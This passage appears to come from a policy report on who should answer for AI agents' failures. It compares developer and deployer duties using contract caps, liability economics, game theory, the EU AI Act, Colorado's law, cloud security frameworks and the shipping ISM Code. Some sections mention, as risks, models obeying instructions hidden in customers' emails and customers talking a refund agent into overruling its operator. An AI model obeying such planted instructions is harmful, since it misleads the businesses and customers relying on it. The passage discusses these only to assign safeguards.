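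The developer gives up a good deal of independence. Ball lists safety work that such a system might encourage, and argues that only the developer of a frontier model could take primary responsibility for it. A developer might check its training data for security weaknesses, make its models harder to manipulate, and monitor use for illicit requests. It might also publish information about its models' risks and let the government test the models for national security threats before release. Ball would apply the oversight to the whole company rather than to each model, because developers update their models often.

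The protection covers tort claims but leaves consumer protection and civil rights law in place, so the FTC could still pursue a certified developer. It also applies only to misuse. If a fraudster rents a model to run a scam, the victims could sue the fraudster but not the certified developer, and they may recover nothing if the fraudster has disappeared. An honest retailer whose agent mixes up two orders has not obviously misused the model, so a claim that the model was defective might survive, depending on how lawmakers defined misuse.

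Ball's plan would address one of Ramakrishnan's worries, that developers avoid investigating risks because plaintiffs may use the findings against them. A certified developer would have less to fear from its own records on misuse, and an outside body would check its work before anything went wrong. But the oversight is voluntary, and a developer will accept it only if the lawsuits it avoids are expensive enough. If negligence claims over misuse rarely succeed, the protection isn't worth much. The kind of strict liability Weil wants would make Ball's plan far more attractive to developers.

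The private bodies would compete, and developers might look for the most lenient one. Ball recognises that this could drive standards down and includes safeguards against it. He is less sure what to do about open-weight models.

Ball argues that rules on how people use AI can easily become onerous, and that even well-designed ones would not be enough to meet the challenges of frontier AI. He proposes shifting liability for misuse towards the customer while asking more of the developer in advance. Someone could accept this proposal and still want developers to have heavy safety duties.

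### Contracts between developers and deployers

Developers can put safety duties on deployers by contract, without waiting for a court or regulator. Anthropic, for example, requires customers to follow its usage policy, which sets out what they must not do or allow. Besides indemnities, the clauses that deal with money include disclaimers, which set out what the developer does not promise, and liability caps, which limit what it will pay.

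The size of a liability cap can matter more than who was at fault. Suppose a retailer pays $3,000 a month for a model, under a contract that caps the developer's liability at a year's fees. A faulty update leads the retailer's agent to pay 5,000 refunds, averaging $60, to people who were not entitled to them. The retailer loses $300,000 and can recover at most $36,000, even if it proves that the developer caused the whole problem. An indemnity against copyright claims would not cover the loss, because nobody is alleging that the agent copied anything.

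Such caps have a reasonable defence. A birthday-card company may use a model to write messages while a retailer uses it to pay refunds, and the developer may charge both the same price for the same amount of text. The retailer knows how much money its agent can move, so it is better placed to limit the loss or insure against it. If the developer had to cover every customer's losses in full, it would have to charge the card company for risks only the retailer was taking.

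This defence depends on the retailer having had some choice about the terms. A large bank may be able to negotiate, but a small shop will usually have to accept the standard contract or go without an agent. Comparing providers may not help much, because nearly all the leading agents depend on three families of models. A system provider might accept more of the risk in return for a higher price, though it would face the model developer's terms itself.

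The retailer can at least limit its losses. If its payment system stops the agent from refunding more than $1,000 a day in total, and staff notice the faulty update within a week, the loss is no more than $7,000. That is below the $36,000 cap, so the cap would no longer prevent the retailer from recovering all of it. A daily limit does not reduce other kinds of harm, such as a leak of customers' addresses, whose cost doesn't depend on how much the agent can spend.

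A liability cap in the developer's contract doesn't bind the customer, who never agreed to it. A customer with a right to a refund can still demand it from the shop. The customer doesn't have to work out which company trained the model, but the shop may have to pay for a fault it didn't cause, under terms it couldn't negotiate. The AI LEAD Act's ban on terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability is one way to reduce that unfairness. The customer could still go to the shop first, and the shop would have a better chance of recovering the money from the developer.

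### Small businesses

A small shop cannot realistically inspect a model, but it can test how the model handles its own refunds. It could give the agent 200 old requests with the decisions removed and compare its answers with the correct ones. If the agent gets all 200 right, the shop can be about 95% confident that it would get fewer than 1.5% of similar requests wrong. (With no errors in *n* independent tests, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*.) For a shop with 500 requests a year, that means at most seven or eight mistakes, few enough for the owner to find and correct. A retailer with a million requests would need a much larger test, but could better afford one.

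Supervision is also easier in some ways for a small business. An owner who handles ten refunds a week can approve each one, and may not need to give the agent any power over payments. Large businesses have more staff to supervise an agent, but also more reason to let it act alone.

Understanding the rules can be harder than running the tests. Participants in the DRCF's discussions with firms about agents said that data protection requirements could take a long time to navigate, and that startups, small organisations and sole traders particularly needed clarity from regulators. A large retailer can hand a duty to its legal department, but in a small shop the same duty may fall on someone who also serves customers and orders stock. This is a good reason to give small deployers simpler duties, such as keeping a spending limit and reviewing a sample of decisions. It is not a good reason to exempt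 them, because customers lose just as much when a small shop's agent makes a mistake as when a large retailer's does.

A small deployer, such as a shop, cannot test for everything. Testing an agent on two hundred ordinary refund requests reveals very little about how it would respond to a skilled attacker, and the results may stop being valid when the developer changes the model. The shop then depends on what the developer tells it. If the law held only the shop responsible, the developer would have less reason to fix the underlying fault, so the rule could backfire. The case for deployer responsibility is much stronger for the choices a shop makes itself, such as how much money its agent can pay out before a person has to review the payment.

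## The case for dividing duties by control

A developer can retrain its model and a retailer can cap the refunds its agent issues, but neither can do both. Some lawyers, lawmakers and security engineers therefore want each company to be responsible for the precautions it can take.

Reed and colleagues would divide responsibility according to what each company contributed to a risk, what it knew, what it controlled and what it could have prevented. In regulated businesses such as banks, their focus, they would still hold the bank primarily responsible for its agent, but they would also apply the rules to its suppliers. They argue that no one in the chain sees all of it. Suppliers may keep their models' known failures confidential. Other risks appear only when one firm's technology interacts with another's, so it's possible that no firm knows about them until the agent starts work.

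### One flaw, a thousand deployers

Economists who study law usually start with cost. If several parties could prevent the same harm, it is cheapest to put the duty on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent it for the least money.

Suppose 1,000 businesses use a model with a flaw, such as a tendency to obey instructions hidden in customers' emails. The flaw costs each business an expected $5,000, or $5 million in all. The developer can repair the model for $2 million, or each business can install its own filter for $3,000, for a total of $3 million.

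Either remedy costs less than the loss it would prevent, but the developer's is $1 million cheaper. If the deployers bear the loss, each will spend $3,000 to avoid losing $5,000, and the same problem will be solved a thousand times. They could instead pay the developer $2,000 each to repair the model, but each has a reason to wait for the others, because the repair to a hosted model reaches every customer, including those that didn't pay. If the developer bears the loss, it will spend $2 million to avoid losing $5 million.

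Which option costs less depends on how many businesses need filters. With 666 deployers or fewer, the filters cost less in total than the repair. They also cost less if only 300 of the 1,000 businesses let the agent read customers' emails, because those 300 can protect themselves for $900,000. A developer may not know how many of its customers are exposed, and a regulator probably knows even less.

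Some precautions are impossible for the developer, however much it spends. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a retailer's agent handles 400 refunds of more than $500 each year and wrongly approves 2% of them. At an average of $900 each, those eight mistakes cost $7,200. Staff could check all 400 requests for $4,000 and catch three-quarters of the mistakes, preventing $5,400 in losses. The developer can't do this checking because it has no staff in the warehouse to see whether the goods were returned.

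Moral hazard can therefore affect either company. The retailer could save $4,000 by dropping the checks if the developer paid for every wrong refund, and the developer could save $2 million by not fixing the email flaw if the deployers bore every loss. Economists call this a bilateral precaution problem because both parties can reduce the harm.

The usual solution is a standard of care. The developer pays if it left a flaw it should have fixed, and otherwise the retailer bears the loss. The developer then fixes the model to avoid paying, and the retailer checks large refunds because it pays for any remaining mistakes.

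Setting the standards is hard because the right amount of care for one company depends on how much the other takes. If a better model halves the agent's mistakes, checking all 400 refunds saves only $2,700 and still costs $4,000, so the retailer should check fewer. Whoever sets the standards has to know both companies' costs and revise the standards when the model changes.

### How a weak rule can reduce safety

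*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to study what happens when safety rules apply to only one company in the chain. In the game, a generalist makes a general-purpose AI model and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. A retailer that builds its own refund agent would be a specialist.

The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both firms. The firms then agree on how to split the revenue. Next, the generalist decides how safe to make its model. The specialist moves last and can add to that safety but not reduce it. If either firm walks away, both earn nothing.

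In the simplest version, safety is the only quality that matters and revenue rises in proportion to it. Call the safety of the generalist's model β₀ and the safety of the finished product β₁. The generalist receives a share δ of the revenue, r is the revenue per unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the two firms' costs. The payoffs are:

- Generalist: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²
- Specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

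Because the costs are squared, each further improvement is more expensive than the last.

If r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the firms split the revenue equally, then without regulation the generalist brings safety up to 0.25, the specialist adds another 0.25, and each firm earns 0.1875. If the regulator then requires the specialist alone to reach 0.49, the generalist can spend nothing on safety, because the specialist has to meet the requirement anyway. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49. The generalist still collects half the revenue, so its earnings rise to 0.245, while the specialist does all the safety work and earns about 0.005, barely more than if it walked away.

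That is a small drop, but with these payoffs any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, and could lower it by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues proved that, in this simple version, whenever both firms get a share of the revenue, some weak minimum for the specialist alone will reduce safety. The range of harmful minimums is wider when the generalist takes a larger share. This is a concern for AI agents because most deployers depend on a few developers with a lot of bargaining power.

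A strict rule for the specialist alone increases safety but hurts the specialist. If the minimum is 1, the generalist does just enough to keep the specialist from withdrawing. The specialist earns nothing, while the generalist earns about 0.41, more than twice what it earned without regulation. A developer could therefore have a selfish reason to support strict rules for its customers.

Rules for both firms work better. With a minimum of 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist, safety doubles to 1 and each firm earns 0.25, more than before. A simple promise could not have achieved this, because once the generalist had raised safety to 0.5, the specialist would have earned more by stopping at 0.75 than by continuing to 1, and the generalist would have expected this. Laufer and colleagues also solved nearly 50,000 games in which the firms invested in performance as well as safety. In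 these games, weak rules aimed mostly at the specialist could still backfire, and suitable rules for both firms could leave both better off.

All of this is theory, with no data from real firms. The model assumes that customers can tell how safe a product is and will pay for safety, and that the regulator catches every violation. It also assumes that the specialist can make up for whatever the generalist leaves out. That is plausible for hidden instructions, since a retailer can buy a filter. It doesn't fit a spending limit, because setting one was never the developer's job, so the developer can't neglect it. The risk of backfiring is greatest for precautions that either company could take.

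### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to model providers, system providers and deployers, so a retailer that builds its own agent has the duties of both a system provider and a deployer. The Act aims to prevent harm, while separate EU product liability rules cover compensation.

Model providers must give information to the firms that build on their models. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks that could have large effects across the EU. A voluntary code of practice explains how. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, the code calls for testing how a model behaves inside an agent with tools, as well as how it answers single questions. It also requires providers to consider the risk of losing control of a model.

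Most of the Act's duties for system providers and deployers apply only to high-risk systems. The provider of such a system must manage its risks and make it accurate and robust, while the deployer has its own duties under Article 26.

A deployer can become a provider by changing what a system is used for. If a company buys a general office assistant and then uses it to rank job applicants, the new purpose makes the system high-risk, and the company takes on a provider's duties. Under Article 25(2), which the EU amended in July 2026, the original provider must then supply technical documentation, explain the system's known limitations and failure modes, and give the company access for testing.

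However, the original provider owes none of this help if it clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for a high-risk use. A company that adapted the system anyway would then have a provider's duties without the information it needs to carry them out. This exception protects providers from customers who ignore their instructions, but it also rewards providers for ruling out difficult uses. In a related case, the European Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026 would not let a provider of a general-purpose system avoid the high-risk rules with a disclaimer alone if its other documents showed that high-risk uses were feasible and foreseeable.

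The July amendments also delayed the high-risk rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and late preparation by national authorities. The new date for stand-alone high-risk systems is 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Act's transparency duties still took effect on 2 August 2026, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports an extension to 2 December 2026 for older systems that generate content.

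| Duty | Who owes it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inform firms that build on a general-purpose model; assess systemic risks of the most capable models | Model provider | In force since August 2025 |
| Make sure people know they are dealing with AI | System provider | In force since August 2026 |
| Mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it | System provider | In force, now including older systems |
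| Support staff in learning about AI | System provider and deployer | In force, in a softer form since July 2026 |
| Manage risks and ensure accuracy in high-risk systems | System provider | Delayed to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Follow instructions and oversee high-risk systems | Deployer | Same delay |

The clearest example of dividing duties by control is a new ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, dates the ban to 2 December 2026. A provider breaks the ban if it supplies a system intended for this purpose, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.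 A business that makes ordinary pictures with a badly protected system therefore does not break the ban if a forbidden image appears by accident.

Ordinary business agents get much less attention. A retailer with a refund agent has to tell customers that they are dealing with AI and help its staff learn about the technology, but under the Act it does not have to set a spending limit. The Act's duty of human oversight will not apply to an employer with a recruitment agent for another year, although data protection and discrimination law already apply. The EU's duties for model providers came first, which at least avoids the order of events that Laufer and colleagues warn about. But those duties mainly cover documentation and very large risks, so they will do little about wrongly refused refunds.

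### Colorado's replacement law

In May 2026, Colorado repealed its 2024 AI law a few weeks before it was due to take effect. The replacement law drops some duties for both developers and deployers (Morrison Foerster, 2026). It will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

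The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated systems that influence important decisions about people in seven areas: education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care and essential government services. Retail refunds are not on the list.

The developer's main duty is to give deployers information. It must describe the system's intended uses, known harmful uses, training data and known limitations, explain how to monitor the system, and announce material updates. The deployer deals with the people affected, and must tell them that it uses the system. If a decision goes against them, the deployer must explain the system's role in plain language within 30 days. They can then ask for a human review, which the deployer must provide if commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the training and authority to overturn the decision, and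 must not simply accept the system's output.

This division makes sense for explaining decisions, because the developer knows the system and the deployer knows the applicant. It does less to prevent bad decisions. The deployer also has to explain some details only as far as the developer has supplied them, so an applicant may learn little if the developer provides poor information.

There is a larger gap for agents that businesses build themselves. Suppose an employer builds a recruitment agent on a general-purpose model and uses it only internally. The act does not count a business as a developer if it builds a system for internal purposes and doesn't make it available to anyone else. It also doesn't count the maker of a component as a developer if the maker doesn't actually know that the component is in a covered system. If the AI company knows nothing about the recruitment agent, the agent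 may have a deployer but no developer, and nobody would owe the developer's duties. The knowledge requirement also gives AI companies a reason not to ask what their customers are building.

### Shared responsibility in the cloud

Technology companies faced a similar problem when businesses began to rent computing from cloud providers. They divided security duties according to how much the customer rented:

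- With infrastructure as a service, the provider runs the buildings, machines and networks, and the customer looks after the software it installs on them.
- With platform as a service, the provider also runs the tools for building applications, and the customer looks after its own application and data.
- With software as a service, the provider runs the finished application, and the customer mainly decides who may use it, for what, and with which data.

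CoSAI applies this division to AI in the framework it approved on 26 May 2026, which divides an AI system into five layers: the business and its users, information, the application, the platform, and the model. Each component should have exactly one accountable party, though others may do some of the work. Accountability for the system prompt, for example, depends on the type of service. A customer that builds its own agent on a rented platform is accountable for the prompt, but if it buys a finished application, the application's developer is accountable. In either case, the model's developer is accountable for the model's built-in safeguards.

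CoSAI also adjusts the division of duties to how independently the agent acts. If a person starts or approves every action, the business using the agent is accountable for what it does. As the agent gains independence, accountability moves to the application's developer and then also to the company that supplies the agent platform. The business still has to decide how far the agent may act alone and when a person must step in. This avoids part of the problem with Interface's levels, because a retailer that removes human approval remains accountable for that choice.

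But at the two highest levels of independence, where people supervise the agent least, the platform company and the application's developer share accountability for its behaviour. This breaks CoSAI's own rule of one accountable party.

The cloud comparison has a more basic weakness. If a customer leaves a storage folder open to the public, engineers can usually tell that the customer's settings caused the leak. But an agent's behaviour comes from the model, the prompt and the incoming text together. A prompt that worked well with one version of a model may fail with the next, and each company can reasonably say that its part hasn't got worse.

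CoSAI's framework also leaves penalties to laws and contracts, so a retailer can't rely on it to make a developer do anything. It could still be a useful checklist when the two companies negotiate.

### Duties for the refund agent

For a retailer that builds its refund agent on a hosted model, the principle leads to a division like this:

| Area | Developer's duty | Retailer's duty |
|---|---|---|
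| General faults, such as obeying hidden instructions | Repair the model and disclose known weaknesses | Restrict what a deceived agent can reach |
| Returns policy and consumer law | Describe how reliably the model follows instructions | Supply the correct rules and test the agent against them |
| Size of refunds | None | Set limits in the payment system |
| Large or unusual refunds | None | Have a trained person approve them |
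| Model updates | Give notice and describe changes in behaviour | Test the agent again before switching |
| Monitoring | Look for faults that affect many customers | Compare refunds with returns records and report suspected model faults |
| Incident response | Investigate, warn other customers, and repair or withdraw the update | Stop refunds, keep the logs and put things right with shoppers |

The retailer has more duties on this list than the developer, mostly because the list is about refunds. For an agent that writes software, the developer's work on general faults would matter more. If the retailer bought a finished agent, the seller would take over some of the testing and have to provide the controls for limits and approvals. If the retailer ran an open-weight model on its own machines, it would have most of the duties over updates.

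Control is often a matter of degree, so the table alone isn't enough to decide every case. A retailer can test whether its agent follows hidden instructions, but a developer with a security team can do it far better. By the least-cost argument, the developer should run the expensive general tests, and the retailer should run the cheap ones that depend on its own tools and records.

### Duties that need both companies

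Monitoring and incident response are the hardest duties to divide. Suppose a shop's agent decides 100 refund requests a week and normally gets one wrong. After a model update, it gets three wrong. Even without the update, chance would produce three or more mistakes in about one week out of twelve, so the shop has little reason to suspect the update. Across 1,000 similar shops, weekly mistakes would rise from 1,000 to 3,000, far too large a rise to be chance. But the developer doesn't have the returns records, so it can't recognise the mistakes. It will notice the pattern only if enough shops count their errors and report them.

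Each company also has a reason to leave the work to the other. Suppose a fault will cost the developer and the retailer $5,000 each unless one of them watches for it, and watching costs $6,000. Neither will do it, because $6,000 is more than either would lose, even though it would prevent $10,000 in combined losses. If watching cost $4,000, it would be worth doing alone, but each would still prefer the other to pay.

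Incidents make this worse because the companies have to act quickly while still unsure what went wrong. CoSAI warns that when nobody has clear responsibility for detecting, containing and repairing a failure, the teams involved blame each other. The retailer may wait for the developer to confirm a fault in the model, while the developer waits for the retailer to rule out a problem with its prompt.

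Assigning each task to one company solves part of the problem. The retailer could be required to pause refunds as soon as losses pass a fixed amount, whatever the cause. It could then have one day to report a suspected model fault, and the developer another day to reply and check whether other customers have the same problem. The two companies could carry out these duties without agreeing on who is to blame. The EU's high-risk rules will require deployers to tell providers about serious incidents, but those rules don't take effect for another year and will not normally cover refund agents.

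Another objection is that companies can choose how much control they have. A developer can publish its weights, a customer can arrange for the developer to keep no records of its traffic, and a retailer can buy an agent it can't pause. If a company's duties shrink with its control, it can avoid them by giving up control. Under the EU's ban on intimate images, the corrective measures a provider must take depend partly on how it released the system, including whether it was open source. It would be fairer to also judge a company on its decision to give up control. A developer that can't recall a model should test it more thoroughly before release, and a retailer shouldn't let an agent pay out money if it can't stop the agent.

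Even a careful list of duties will leave some out. Reed and colleagues would assign the missing duties mainly to the regulated business that uses the agent. Merchant shipping has a stricter rule that assigns them to the one company named as responsible for the ship.

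## How shipping makes one company answer for a ship's safety

International shipping rules make one company responsible for a ship's safety. The company can hire its crew from an agency, send the ship to an outside yard for repairs and buy navigation software from a specialist, but it stays responsible for the whole operation. A similar rule for AI agents would be a fourth answer to the question of who should prevent harm. It would make one named business responsible for every safety duty, including any the law doesn't list.

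Governments adopted the rule after a disaster in which several people could have made sure a ship's doors were shut, but none did.

### The Herald of Free Enterprise

On 6 March 1987, the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge in Belgium for Dover with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck and the ship capsized within minutes. The Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* gives the death toll as 193, five more than the official inquiry had confirmed when it reported that September.

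The assistant bosun, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The bosun, his immediate superior, was the last person to leave the car deck, but he did not think closing the doors was one of his duties. The chief officer, who had to make sure someone closed them, went up to the bridge while they were still open. The captain could not see the doors from there, and his standing orders let him assume the ship was ready to sail if nobody reported a problem.

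Mr Justice Sheen, the judge who led the inquiry, blamed the captain, the chief officer and the assistant bosun, but he found that the underlying faults lay higher up in the company that ran the ferry. Its directors had not understood that they were responsible for managing their ships safely. He wrote that the company was "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom. Another of its ferries had sailed with open doors in 1983, and captains had asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut. Managers ashore dismissed the idea, and one asked whether the captains also needed an indicator to show that the storekeeper was awake and sober. The company fitted the lights to the Herald's sister ships within days of the disaster.

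Dividing duties by control might not have saved the ferry. The crew already controlled the doors, and the managers already controlled spending on equipment. The bosun's clear idea of his own duties even contributed to the problem. The company had nobody ashore whose job was to take the captains' request seriously and get the money for it.

Britain made rules on ship management before the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that writes shipping rules. *MSIS 2 International Management Code for the Safe Operation of Ships* (2023), the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's instructions for British surveyors, describes rules from 1988 that covered some passenger ships. Each ship had to carry a book of operating instructions, and its owner had to nominate a person ashore to oversee its operation. The IMO published guidelines on ship management in 1989 and 1991, and adopted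 the International Safety Management (ISM) Code on 4 November 1993.

The Code was voluntary at first. In May 1994, governments agreed to make it binding by adding a chapter to SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea. After another ferry, the Estonia, sank that September, the European Union applied the Code early to car ferries on regular routes, from July 1996. The Code became mandatory worldwide on 1 July 1998 for passenger ships, tankers, bulk carriers and a few other types on international voyages. Most other cargo ships of 500 tons or more followed on 1 July 2002, fifteen years after the Herald sank.

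The Code mainly covers management rather than equipment. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency cites an estimate that human error causes 80% to 90% of accidents at sea, and investigators in the 1980s repeatedly traced accidents to poor management, both on board and ashore.

### One Company for each ship

The Irish Statute Book's *Merchant Shipping (International Safety Management) (Amendment) Regulations, 1999* (1999) reprints the Code as IMO adopted it in 1993. IMO has amended the Code several times since, but the basic roles are the same.

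The Code calls the responsible business the "Company". The Company is the shipowner, unless another organisation or person has assumed responsibility for operating the ship and agreed to take over "all the duties and responsibility imposed by the Code". That other party could be a ship manager (a firm that runs ships for their owners) or a bareboat charterer (which rents a ship without a crew and operates it as its own).

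The owner is the Company by default, so every ship has a Company. If the owner hires a manager that never agrees to take over the Code's duties, the owner keeps them. Colorado's new AI law has no such default, so when an employer builds its own recruitment agent, there may be no one who owes the developer's duties for it.

The transfer also has to be complete. A manager can't become the Company for maintenance while the owner remains the Company for crew training. The two can divide the work and the cost in a private contract, but not the duty under the Code. The Code defines the Company as the owner "or" another organisation, but the Irish regulations define it as the owner "and" any other organisation that has taken over, which a court might read as keeping both responsible.

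Under Section 3.1 of the Code, if someone other than the owner is responsible for operating the ship, the owner must report that party's full name and details to the flag state, the country where the ship is registered. The word "must" is unusually firm for the Code, since most of its requirements use "should" and depend on SOLAS for their binding force. The report means that a government that finds a problem with the ship knows which company to call before there has been an accident.

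No such register exists for ordinary business agents. Under a rule like section 3.1, the retailer would be responsible for its refund agent from the start. If it outsourced customer service to another firm, that firm could take over the responsibility only if it agreed to accept all of it and the retailer reported the change. The developer would become the responsible company only if it agreed to run the agent.

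In practice, the shipping rule is close to holding the deployer mainly responsible, but it also requires written procedures, named people and inspections before any accident. Other laws determine who pays if an accident happens.

### What the Company has to do

Each Company must write and maintain a safety management system that includes a safety policy, operating instructions, defined levels of authority, procedures for reporting accidents and preparing for emergencies, and internal audits. The Code leaves details, such as whether a ferry needs a light for its bow doors, to the Company because, according to its preamble, no two shipping companies are the same. The Company must identify equipment whose sudden failure could be dangerous and take specific measures to make it reliable, including regular tests of backup systems and other equipment not in continuous use.

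A retailer could follow this last requirement almost word for word. The cap on daily refunds and the switch that stops the agent may go unused for months, so the retailer might not discover that one of them is broken until it needs it. Testing both every month would cost very little.

The crew must report accidents, hazardous situations and failures to meet the Code's requirements (non-conformities), and the Company must investigate them and correct the cause. Internal auditors should be independent of the area they audit, unless the Company is too small for that. A small shop would need the same exception, since the owner who sets up the agent may be the only person available to check it.

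The Code addresses the captains' ignored request by requiring every Company to name a designated person ashore, at least one person on land who has direct access to the highest level of management. That person monitors the safety of each ship and makes sure that it gets enough resources and support. The Irish regulations go further and require the designated person to ensure proper provision for each ship's crew, equipment and maintenance. The Company must choose someone who knows how ships work and give that person enough authority and resources.

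The directors could still have refused a designated person's request for the Herald's light, but they would have heard the request from someone whose job was safety. At a retailer, an employee who notices the agent rejecting valid returns will probably tell the head of customer service, who may have a target for cutting costs. A designated person would give that employee another route to the directors.

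The Code also protects the captain, or "master". The safety management system must make clear that the master has "the overriding authority and the responsibility to make decisions" about safety and pollution, and can ask the Company for help. If the managers want the ship to sail into a storm to meet a delivery date, the master can refuse. The Company is responsible for the ship's safety but also earns money when the ship sails, so the Code lets the master overrule it on these decisions.

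### Two certificates and three kinds of inspector

A Company needs a Document of Compliance for itself and a Safety Management Certificate for each ship. The Document of Compliance covers the Company's management ashore and applies only to the types of ship it runs, so a Company that runs only bulk carriers can't add an oil tanker under its existing document. The Safety Management Certificate shows that a ship's crew follows the Company's safety system. It makes sense to check both, because a crew may not follow the manuals, even if they are excellent.

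Both certificates last up to five years. Under the Irish regulations, the government audits the Company every year and each ship once between the second and third anniversaries of its certificate. When a Company takes over a ship, British surveyors can issue a temporary certificate for up to six months. They first check that the master and officers know the safety management system and that the Company plans its own audit of the ship within three months.

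If Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency withdraws a Company's Document of Compliance, every ship's certificate that depends on it also becomes invalid, and the agency can detain the ships. The Company therefore has a reason to care about its worst ship, which could stop the whole fleet. Under a similar rule for AI, a retailer with a badly managed refund agent might also have to switch off its recruitment agent until it had fixed its procedures.

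The flag state is responsible for the audits and certificates. It can do the work itself or authorise a recognized organization, usually a classification society, a private body that sets technical standards for ships and surveys them. Britain decided to keep the job for its own officials. However, it may delegate the audit of a Company that runs only a few British ships in a larger international fleet, if none of the Company's ships carry passengers.

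A shipowner can choose where to register a ship, and might choose a country with lenient inspectors. As a second check, countries inspect foreign ships that enter their ports, a system called port state control. The Irish regulations apply to foreign ships in Irish waters, and let officials board a ship, ask for the certificates and detain the ship until its Company has corrected a failure. The regulations alone don't show how often these inspections find an unsafe operator.

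For the refund agent, the roles would translate roughly as follows:

| In shipping | Nearest equivalent for a refund agent |
|---|---|
| Company | The retailer, unless another firm agrees to run the agent and take over every duty |
| Owner's report to the flag state | None |
| Designated person ashore | An employee who monitors the agent's safety and can go straight to the directors |
| Master | The employee on duty who can stop refunds |
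| Safety management system | Written limits, tests, approval rules and plans for failures |
| Document of Compliance | None |
| Safety Management Certificate | None |
| Flag state | A national regulator such as the CMA, though it does not certify agents |
| Port state control | A regulator in another country where the retailer has customers |

### Where the model developer would fit

The developer is not in this table because the ISM Code has no role quite like it. Three parties in shipping resemble it in some ways: the shipbuilder, the owner who controls a ship's budget and the agency that supplies its crew. These comparisons are analogies and have no standing in maritime law.

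A shipbuilder makes a complex and dangerous machine, then hands it to a business that decides where to take it. The ISM Code covers how ships are run, so it gives the builder no duties. But other rules cover a ship's structure, stability and fire protection, and surveyors check the design and construction before the ship enters service. Making one company responsible for a ship's operation therefore does not exempt the builder from safety rules. Similarly, a country could require every business to answer for its own agents and still require developers to test their models before release.

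The comparison works best for open weights, where the developer gives up control at delivery much as a shipyard does. It works less well in other respects. A shipyard usually knows whether it is building a ferry or an oil tanker, and the buyer often sends its own inspectors to the yard, whereas the retailer buys a general-purpose model and has no chance to inspect its training.

If the owner has hired a manager to be the Company, the manager is responsible for safety, but the owner may still decide whether to pay for a new pump. Similarly, a retailer may be responsible for its agent, but only the developer can decide to spend $2 million on repairing a flaw in the model. Shipping has had trouble with companies that are responsible for work and money they don't control, and the same could happen with AI.

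But the payments go in opposite directions. The shipowner pays the manager and can dismiss it, whereas the retailer pays the developer and can, at least in theory, switch to another. The owner also has a lot at stake in a single ship, while the developer may lose just one of many thousands of customers if a retailer's agent fails badly.

A crewing agency supplies trained people who then take orders from the Company. These people are the most natural comparison for a refund agent, which does work that the shop's staff used to do. The ISM Code requires the Company to make sure that its master is properly qualified and knows the safety management system, that its crew hold the right certificates, and that new arrivals learn their duties. An agency can send an officer who knows how to fight a fire, but the Company has to show that officer where this ship keeps its pumps. Similarly, a developer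 can supply a model that can interpret complaints, but the shop has to provide its own returns policy.

This comparison leaves out how seafarers qualify. A government certifies that a ship's officer is competent, so the Company doesn't have to rely on the word of the agency that supplied the officer, but no government certifies that a model is competent to handle refunds. A developer can also change a model's behaviour overnight, which an agency can't do with an officer's judgement. And ten thousand copies of a model will tend to make the same mistake, unlike two officers from the same agency.

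### Differences between ships and agents

A developer that hosts a model can change how it behaves while the retailer's agent is dealing with customers, whereas a shipbuilder cannot alter a ship's steering from shore once it leaves the yard. The ISM Code works partly because the Company controls most of what happens on its ship from day to day. A retailer that was solely responsible for its agent would have to answer for changes to the model that it didn't make and perhaps didn't know about.

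Models can also change much more often than inspectors visit. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency warns its surveyors that they may not see a British cargo ship for up to three years. OpenAI gave about six months' notice before shutting down one of its image models, so an agent could run on several models between two visits. This is less damaging than it seems, because the certificates cover the Company's management as well as the ship's condition. An auditor could check that the retailer tests its agent before switching models, and that check would still be useful after the next switch. But if the developer changed a hosted model without telling anyone, the retailer would have no reason to run the test.

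The most important difference may be that one flaw in an AI model can affect thousands of deployers at once. Suppose 1,000 retailers each have a 1% chance of a serious agent failure in any year. If the failures are independent, a regulator can expect about ten a year, and more than 20 in fewer than one year out of 500, so a team that can investigate 20 a year would almost always be big enough. Now suppose the retailers all use the same model, and the only failures come from a flaw that has a 1% chance of appearing each year and affects all of them. The average is still ten failures a year, but there would be none for decades and then 1,000 in the same week.

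Shipping has some shared risks too, such as a faulty engine part in many ships of the same design. But ships mostly have different crews and sail in different waters, so making each Company responsible for its own ships works fairly well. If 1,000 retailers used agents built on the same AI model, each could have a good safety management system and they could still all fail at the same time. Someone would also have to be responsible for the model itself, and the developer is the obvious candidate.

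Finally, an AI agent doesn't face the consequences that give a ship's captain reason to be careful. A captain who takes a foolish risk may drown or lose a career. The Herald inquiry suspended the captain's certificate for a year and the chief officer's for two. A retailer can switch off or replace an agent, but it can't punish the agent in a way that would make the next one more careful, so the reasons to take care have to apply to people and companies.

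The master's overriding authority should go to a person rather than to the AI agent. Letting a refund agent overrule the retailer whenever it judged that safety required it would be unwise, partly because a customer might talk the agent into it. An employee who suspects that the agent is paying out wrongly should be able to stop all refunds at once, without first asking a manager who is worried about complaints.

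### Ships with a master on shore

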